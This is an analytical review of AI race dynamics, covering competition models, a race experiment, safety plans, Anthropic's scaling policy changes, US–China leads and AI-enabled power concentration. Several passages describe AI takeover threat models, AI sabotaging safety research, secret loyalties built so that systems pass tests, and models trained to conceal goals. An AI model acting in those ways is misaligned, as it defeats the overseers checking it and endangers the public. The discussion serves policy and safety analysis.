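Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models takeoff speed as partly a result of competition, whereas most debates treat it as a fact about the technology. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning. In the main example, a one-year head start makes a laboratory 2.5 times as likely to win as a given rival.

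Slower research leaves more time for safety work, so each month of delay reduces the total danger by some amount, *V*. If a single rule bound every laboratory, the industry would accept another month as long as *V* exceeded *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for its profits. A laboratory choosing for itself gets the full benefit of arriving sooner, but by speeding up alone it adds only 1/*N* of the danger that all *N* would add by speeding up together. It also improves its chance of the prize. It accepts another month only if

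*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how much an early finish improves the odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 8.25% a month, 33 times what the industry as a whole would require.

| Who sets the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
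|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a third competitor does far more damage than adding a fourth or fifth, because four labs already spend all they can on capability research. Takeoff also gets shorter as more rivals enter. If something like this happens in reality, a forecaster who finds that fast takeoffs are more dangerous may be seeing the effect of competition.

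One careful laboratory can't reduce the risk much alone. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that three laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research. The row for three racing laboratories is therefore an input to the model, not evidence of its accuracy. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the share of the gap between racing and coordination explained by the prize falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. With takeoffs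 shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes three laboratories use half their computing power for capability research.

The direction of the effect is more reliable. Gan normally divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, from one laboratory to five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives. They also identify a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but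 whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

More rivals could be dangerous even without pressure to hurry. Rendall and colleagues note that people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Each additional laboratory therefore adds another chance that someone will wrongly judge a dangerous system to be safe.

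This seems to favour mergers, but neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Gan counts concentrated power as a harm, so a merger that removed the last competitor would look like an unqualified success in their models.

### A race that nobody can lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, safety is zero when the leader is tied, because its lead (Δ) is zero. Gan finds the opposite for laboratories that publish every capability advance immediately. They then all work from the same frontier and slow to the pace of the common rule.

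The two results differ because of what a laboratory can gain by hurrying. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tied team wins everything by cutting its precautions slightly. With instant publication, extra speed moves all the laboratories forward together, so it doesn't improve any laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research also increases the danger for the whole group in the same proportion as it shortens the wait, so nobody gains by leaving the risk to others. Small leads are dangerous because a rival can overturn them by cutting its precautions slightly.

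No industry has come close to this ideal. A laboratory that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for that time, and one that holds back its best ideas has a reason to race again. The result also doesn't account for what terrorists or foreign governments would do with the published work. Today's open models trail the leading ones by half a year, and the leading companies are secretive, so most of the competition remains.

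### Do followers gamble?

A developer that expects to lose gives up less by taking risks. Suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and either can add ten percentage points to its chance of winning by accepting a 20% risk that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. Taking the risk would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90% but lower its chance of winning safely from 80% to 72%, so it declines. The follower accepts, because its chance of winning rises from 20% to 30% and its chance of winning safely rises from 20% to 24%.

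A follower with almost no chance of winning may stop taking risky shortcuts. If the same shortcut raised its chance of winning only from 1% to 1.1%, its chance of winning safely would fall to 0.88%. Economists have long known that firms that fall far behind in patent races can become discouraged in a similar way. Followers are therefore likely to be most reckless when they are clearly behind but still have a realistic chance of winning.

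Their behaviour also depends on what second place is worth. Gan solves the model only for laboratories that start level, but the same payoffs show what one that is ahead or behind would gain by speeding up. If *p* is its chance of winning, Π is the prize and *B* is the value of the business that every surviving laboratory keeps, arriving one month earlier raises its expected reward by a proportion of about

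*κp*(1 − *p*)Π / (Π*p* + *B*).

The table applies this to one leader and two followers tied behind it. In the first pair of columns, each laboratory keeps a business worth a third of the prize, as in Gan's example. In the second pair, the losers get nothing.

| Leader's margin | Leader's gain, losers keep a business | Each follower's gain, losers keep a business | Leader's gain, losers get nothing | Each follower's gain, losers get nothing |
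|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 year | 2.1% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 2 years | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.6% |

A wider margin reduces the leader's gain from hurrying, whether or not second place is worth having. The followers' gain from hurrying falls if second place is worth having and rises if it isn't. Companies that trail can usually still find customers, but a government that expects the winner to dominate the world may believe that coming second is worthless. The danger that a follower will gamble to catch up is therefore probably greater between countries than between companies.

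This calculation leaves out how much danger the follower would add and how its rivals would respond. It also assumes that laboratories learn nothing about their chances by waiting. According to Fudenberg and Koh, competitors in a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe can learn more by waiting. That could give a follower a reason to hold back.

### An experiment with human players

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and used the decisions of 338 in their main analysis. They paired the players, and each ran a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned the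 player 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The player who got furthest won 100 units, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

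In the 90% group, two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would each expect about 59 units. A player who switched to Unsafe once, against an opponent who never did, would win outright but would face a 10% risk of a setback, so that player would expect about 99 units. If both players chose Unsafe throughout, each would expect about 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. Players did choose Unsafe more often in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10%.

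The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis did not account for first-round choices. The effect seems to reverse after a player's own Unsafe choice. If the opponent had chosen Safe, the coefficients imply that each step of lead raises the odds of choosing Unsafe again by almost a fifth. Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe choices helped them win.

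The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were more than 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.002). These results support the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors more than the idea that falling behind causes it.

Even a strong effect of falling behind in this game would be hard to apply to AI. Setbacks hit only players who won or tied, so a player who was sure to lose could take the extra 1.4 units each round at no risk. A losing laboratory that caused a global catastrophe would still suffer along with everyone else. The players were also members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and the game lasted about ten rounds. Company executives would face regulators, shareholders and more than one rival.

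Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own. It extends earlier work by Han and others, most of which left out strategies that respond to the opponent's moves. Two of the four strategies in this model copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players copy success closely, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy.

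A much noisier version of the model fits the players' choices better. A strategy that earned 50 units more than another would be copied almost every time in the strict version, but only 62% of the time in the noisy one. Fernández Domingos and Han designed the strategies after seeing the data, so the fit isn't an independent test. The strategies also don't respond to the size of the lead, so the model can't show whether followers gamble.

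### When a reckless follower matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know only their own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.15. But the stronger team always wins, so the weaker team's lower safety never causes harm. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that only the more advanced firm creates danger. In both models, a wider margin looks good partly because the follower's systems can do no harm.

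That assumption is reasonable if takeoff is shorter than the lead, because the leader may then be able to stop the follower from building something dangerous. It is a poor assumption if takeoff lasts several years, because a careless follower could cause a catastrophe during that time without taking the lead.

The best-supported prediction is therefore that a wider margin makes the leader more careful, provided that it sees the danger and that safety research isn't hopelessly far behind. More rivals increase total risk under most assumptions. The effect of a wider margin on total risk is less certain. It probably reduces total risk when the rivals are companies that can accept second place, or when takeoff is short. When the rivals are governments that can't accept second place, a wide but still beatable lead during a long takeoff might only move the danger from the leader to the follower.

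## How much safety can a leader buy with its lead?

A developer uses up its lead when it slows capability work to do safety work and lets its rivals get closer. The racing models suggest that a wider margin makes a developer more willing to do this, but they are less informative about how much safety it gains. That depends on how fast safety research moves and whether followers can keep up their pace once the leader slows down. It also depends on whether the leader slows down at all, which at least one leading company has become less willing to promise.

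### The frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer can keep the frontier inside the range in three ways. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the range ends, and capability restraint means stopping before the frontier gets there. In his account, the developer has to be willing to stop because evaluation is imprecise.

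Carlsmith's model has no numbers, but some invented ones show what a lead is worth in it. Suppose the leader's frontier is at 60 and gains 5 points a month, while its safety range ends at 70 and gains 3. The frontier reaches the edge of the range after five months. A rival 12 points behind, with the same speed and the same safety research, reaches the edge after 11 months. By holding back, the leader can therefore postpone the first unsafe system by

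12 / (5 − 3) = 6 months.

At the leader's normal pace, a 12-point lead equals only 2.4 months. It gives the leader six months because the range keeps growing while the rival approaches. If safety research gained only 1 point a month, the same lead would give the leader three months.

The result depends heavily on whether the rival can use the leader's safety research. If the rival's range ends at 60 instead of 70, the rival passes that limit after six months, and the leader's restraint gains the world only one month. A leader might therefore get more from its lead by publishing its safety methods than by pausing for longer, if the rival would use them.

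A leader with only a few months of lead also has to decide when to use them. More capable AI systems can do more of the safety research, so a month spent on it late in the takeoff could produce far more than a month early on. But those systems may also be able to sabotage the research, and a developer with poor risk evaluation might wait too long without knowing it. The leader should also save some of its lead if it plans to let trusted AI systems build their own safer successors, because those systems will need time to do so.

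### Five plans

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how much time people in power are willing to provide for safety. It also includes a fifth plan, Plan E, for the worst case.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who provides it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled takeoff |
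| B | 1–3 years | The US government | A focused safety effort |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company, from its own lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handover of research to AI |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Getting useful research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
| E | None | Nobody | Trying to increase political will |

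Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and only part of the difference comes from having ten more years. Governments that cooperated for a decade would probably also enforce safety standards and take warnings seriously, which would lower the risk further. A company that somehow got a ten-year lead by itself therefore shouldn't expect to reach 7%.

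Plan C is the only plan in which a company uses its own lead to improve safety. The gap between the best American and Chinese models falls within Plan C's range of two to nine months, but the leading American companies are only weeks apart. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leadership of AI companies especially important.

### When does waiting stop being worthwhile?

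Delay has downsides even when no rival is catching up. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers a world that could stop and restart AI development at will. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.) About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Civilisation also faces other existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1% a year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

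On this reasoning, the length of a pause should depend on how fast the risk is falling, not how high it is. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by looking only at the interests of people alive now. He found that a delay of more than a few years is rarely good for them, even if the initial risk is 99%. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and expects that a wise civilisation would wait several years. Both object to keeping AI development frozen until someone can prove it safe.

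Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year of safety work removes 40% of what is left. The risk falls to 30% after one year and about 2% after six, and the seventh year is the first to reduce it by less than one percentage point. A company with a six-month lead could only reduce the risk to 39% before its rivals caught up. Unless safety research makes almost no progress, a leader will use up its lead long before further waiting stops being worthwhile.

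A company or country that uses up its lead on safety also risks letting its rival win. Carlsmith worries in particular about democracies losing ground to authoritarian governments, and thinks many advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. For a leader that shares this worry, giving up the last month of its lead is much worse than giving up the first.

### Would a company spend its lead?

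Anthropic once had a rule that looked like a promise to slow down for safety. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it couldn't put the required protections in place first. The commitment applied whatever other developers did.

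Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

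Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it seemed. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, explains that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

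Carlsmith distinguishes between burning a lead, in which a developer slows down but stays in front, and dropping out of the race, in which it accepts that it will fall behind. Anthropic's argument is a good one against dropping out but much less convincing against burning a lead, because a developer that is still in front hasn't yet let anyone else set the pace. A rule that allows a pause only with a significant lead fits this distinction well, but it will hardly ever allow one when the second-best company is a few weeks behind.

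The most demanding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, shows how the company plans to manage without a pause. Anthropic would reach this threshold, which covers automated AI research, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if AI progress doubled from its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, just short of a doubling, although METR and the policy may use different baselines.

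At that point Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models for hidden goals, and publish reports reviewed by an outside expert. In Carlsmith's terms, these measures extend the safety range or show more clearly where it ends. None of them involves halting development, and Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by acting alone. Plan C assumes that the leader would stop for several months at about this stage, which is more restraint than the most explicit published policy offers.

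### Should America try to widen its lead?

If leads are too short to be useful, one answer is to lengthen them. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months, which requires tighter chip controls, less distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. In the second, the United States leaves its chip controls as they are, and Chinese companies come close to the frontier or overtake it.

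Apart from its fear of authoritarian rule, Anthropic gives two reasons to think that the first world would be safer. First, when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Second, talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The racing models support the first reason. The second is more doubtful, because a government that sees another country deliberately holding it back may distrust any proposal to slow down.

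*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues the opposite. Racing leaves less time with each generation of AI, so a country could gain a longer lead and still have less time for safety work.

Which side is right depends on how the lead grows. Suppose the American takeoff would last 36 months and China would finish six months later, in month 42. If America is willing to use up its whole lead, it has 42 months for safety work. If America races and finishes in month 24, its lead grows to 18 months, but it gains no time because China still finishes in month 42, and it goes through the early stages faster. If America instead keeps its old pace and chip controls delay China by a year, the lead also grows to 18 months, but America now has until month 54.

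Most of Anthropic's recommendations would slow the follower, so the objection applies to them less than to a crash programme. It still partly applies, because the revenue from faster adoption would speed up the leader too. Carlsmith also points out that if every developer races to build a lead it can use up later, none may end up with much of one.

A national lead of 18 months would not give any one American company 18 months for safety work, because its American competitors would still be only weeks behind it. The companies could use the national lead for safety work only if something slowed them all together, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that ordinary regulation could do this. Companies could keep competing and keep their trade secrets, but each would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next system was safe before building it. The regulator would not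 need to build AI systems itself, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any.

A country could also use its lead as leverage over other countries instead of as extra time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. A large lead would make both more effective. But a coalition that relied on overwhelming AI-powered military strength would greatly concentrate power, which Carlsmith finds among the most worrying parts of any plan for restraint.

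### Would China catch up if America slowed down?

ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would probably slow China too, because so much of China's speed comes from following America. It therefore doubts the common objection that China would keep its old speed and eventually take the lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind by release date and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American advances. It adds roughly two months to the present gap to account for models that American companies have built but not yet released.

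ChinaTalk treats two kinds of slowdown separately. The first is a longer wait before release. If American companies held every new model for an extra six months and Chinese progress didn't slow, the gap between released models would shrink from seven months to one. But Chinese companies would then have little left to learn from copying American models, because the newest one available would be barely better than their own.

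| What Chinese companies lose | Gap between released models | Gap to the best unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, nothing lost | 7 months | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, nothing lost | 1 month | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, three months lost | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six-month delay, six months lost | 7 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk argues that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. Delays would also give defenders more time to prepare before the public gets a dangerous capability. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, they don't slow the growth of capabilities. A company that still uses the model for its own research keeps advancing its frontier, so the delay does little for misalignment unless it also covers internal use.

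The second kind of slowdown limits what companies can put into their research, such as computing power or automated researchers. This does slow the frontier, but it also shrinks the lead. If each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months, as the compute estimates imply, American companies that gave up half their chips would lose that much of a seven-month lead, and giving up about three-quarters would lose them nearly all of it. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on inputs would take away a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

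Halving the chips also delays each later American model by about three and a quarter months, and the leader loses a month of lead for each month of delay. It loses less if China also slows down because it has fewer new advances to copy. A ban on automated research could shrink the lead more. If AI had started to speed up research substantially, Chinese companies that were free to use it might gain on the Americans with every generation of models.

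In the most extreme case, the leader halts development completely. A follower six and a half months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the follower would need two halvings, or 16 months, to catch up through algorithms alone, or just under ten months if its stock of chips also doubled every year. Both times are longer than the lead itself because a follower on its own improves more slowly than the frontier has been improving. These figures are rough, since algorithms might improve more slowly if American companies stopped making discoveries, or much faster if AI took over the research.

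ChinaTalk's argument is strongest if Chinese companies still depend on American models, and the new defences against distillation could reduce that dependence. OpenAI reports that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If the defences hold, America's lead should grow even without a slowdown, but delaying releases would set China back less, because Chinese companies would already be copying less.

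Protections against copying a leader's models may not hold. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and that other models become much better when they train on the result. Coding remains the hardest skill to protect, since customers can also see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have copied coding more than any other skill, and coding also matters most for automating AI research.

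### Giving up the lead by agreement

Greenblatt's Plan A needs about ten years, far more than any lead could provide. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes how governments might gain that time. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a verified slowdown, the proposal Thomas Larsen described to Axios. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the group's alternatives, which include sabotaging China, using some of the lead for safety, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely.

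*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the leader gives up its lead through a deal rather than using it. The deal bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research and requires the data centres that train frontier models to publish their methods. Companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability. If the deal breaks down, kill switches controlled by the other side can destroy chips built since the deal began.

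Publishing everything would remove what Carlsmith considers a serious obstacle to such agreements. An international body can't judge whether a new American system is safe without learning how it works, and Americans would expect any Chinese staff to pass on what they learned. The leading country therefore has to accept losing its lead in algorithms, even if the deal later collapses. In *AI 2040*, it gives up that lead at the start and relies on control of chips for protection.

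A secret project would still benefit from better algorithms, which have recently halved the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months. Carlsmith calculates that if this rate continued while the leaders made no progress, a project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Preventing a secret project from catching up for ten years would mean limiting it to roughly 1/33,000 of the leaders' computing power. If each halving took 14 months, a limit of 1/380 would be enough.

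The real limit would be less strict if the agreement slowed research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could give countries reasonable confidence for at least a few years but doubts they would work for decades. Those first years would also be the most valuable for safety research.

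## Does slower diffusion trade misuse for concentrated power?

When dangerous capabilities spread slowly, fewer people can use them as weapons and defenders have longer to prepare. But until others catch up, the few people who control the best AI can do things that nobody else can match or even check. A policy that lowers the risk of misuse could therefore raise the risk of concentrated power.

### More attackers before defences exist

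In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the attack to show what a group with limited expertise can do. It argues that AI could give a similar group step-by-step help with designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it.

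They think attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A new germ spreads while researchers look for a vaccine. Power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years, because the operator can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. AI that finds flaws is little help to an operator who can't install the repairs, but it can help an attacker, who needs only one flaw.

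Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers, but would restrict one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They worry more about someone publishing a dangerous model's weights than about a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make a bioweapon.

### Power without cooperation

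Slow diffusion poses a different danger, concentrated power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and these people sometimes refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI much more capable than today's could remove this check.

The most obvious way AI could concentrate power is by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, so their makers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene. Strikes against the new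 ruler would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. An army that tested its robots carefully before buying them might still miss the loyalty, because the AI that designed them could have designed them to pass the tests. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals, although Forethought describes the deception so far as basic and easy to detect.

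The last danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses all human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could take over the army's robots, secretly build their own weapons, or use the AI's advice to weaken a constitution by legal means. Automated research could make their advantage enormous even if they kept a model to themselves for only a few months. Many of the company's employees now use versions with few safeguards, but automation might leave only senior executives with that access.

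Of these dangers, only exclusive access depends directly on the lag. A president could fill an army with loyal robots even if every country had equally good AI. Secret loyalties depend on the lag indirectly, because auditors have more trouble finding them when their AI is weaker than the AI that hid them. Fast diffusion would therefore reduce the danger of a coup without removing it. Forethought likewise thinks the risk would be significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several equally capable companies.

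The American nuclear monopoly is only partly reassuring, because a leader with robot soldiers could more easily ignore a public that wanted its troops home.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, treats the lag as an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. This is a more modest goal than keeping dangerous AI away from attackers forever.

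Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. To control the frontier, a government can concentrate on the few projects with the largest data centres, but stopping novices from getting help with smallpox gets harder each year because the cost of building a model with that skill keeps falling. Toner imagines a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

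The buffer starts once there is a clear forecast, which can be before the capability exists. Suppose tests in January show that by July models will be able to guide a novice through making a virus, and an open-weight model can do so the following March. The diffusion lag is eight months, but the buffer is 14. Delaying the open model by three months or making the forecast three months earlier would lengthen the buffer equally. But the earlier forecast has a big advantage, because it gives defenders more time without giving insiders a longer period of exclusive access.

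Toner thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such novices meaningful help. She suggests using such buffers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop drugs that work against many viruses, and help critical infrastructure operators rebuild their security. Many of these measures don't require AI.

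On this view, restrictions give society time to prepare but don't themselves reduce the danger. If nobody improves DNA screening during an eight-month delay, the public is as exposed at the end as it would have been at the start. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew the same distinction earlier. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. It recommends adaptation alongside efforts to limit the spread, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

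Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive together if AI advances very quickly, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. She also doesn't extend the argument to misaligned AI, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Restriction or resilience?

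Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record where each chip goes, and a chip could shut itself down if it left its permitted country. Companies would protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal staff. Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as good as an expert virologist, though virologists could still use such models after an identity check.

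In effect, Hendrycks and his co-authors want a short lag between great powers, rather than a monopoly for one of them, and a very long lag before terrorists get the same capabilities. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed likely to dominate them, first by spying and hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. They also reject security tight enough to keep out a superpower's spies, partly because it would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. A short lag between great powers would make it harder for one country to dominate the others, but it would do little to prevent a coup, since a handful of officials could control the AI within each country.

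The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that restrictions make everyone depend on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails and other defences may not be ready. Restrictions also leave fewer models in use, so one flaw can affect many products, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. On bioweapons, they reply that plenty of information is already online and that governments should control dangerous materials and equipment, whether or not an attacker uses AI.

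They are also more optimistic about computer security. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

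The two sides disagree less about hacking than about biology. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. If both concessions are right, AI that finds software flaws will help a browser's maker but endanger a hospital, at least until someone pays for the hospital's defences. In biology, controls on materials work against every attacker, but a single supplier that doesn't screen its orders could be enough to let an attacker cause a pandemic.

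Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case about how long restrictions can work. They estimate that the best models available to the public, whether paid or open, are at most a few months behind the frontier. Open-weight models alone lag by about eight months, but even that is short compared with the time it takes to replace a water company's software or build vaccine factories.

They accept some delays. They consider chip export controls a modest measure and think well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. Toner also supports keeping new frontier models private for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a government trying to make a temporary barrier permanent would need ever greater powers, including control over open weights and perhaps over which research people may publish. They compare this with earlier US government attempts to restrict encryption, which included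 a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

That objection is weaker if superintelligence is near. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension between the two approaches "inescapable", because wider access protects people from those who would abuse AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

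### What openness does to the race

Bostrom examined this conflict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still published much of their work. He reasoned that if developers released their code and ideas as promptly as they could, more of them would have nearly the best AI, which would make it less likely that a small group could seize control of the future.

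But closer competition would leave a laboratory less time to pause for safety work, as in the racing models. It would also make a safe design impractical if it ran, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Fast diffusion may therefore increase the danger from misaligned AI as well as from misuse, so treating the choice as one between misuse and concentrated power omits one of fast diffusion's main disadvantages.

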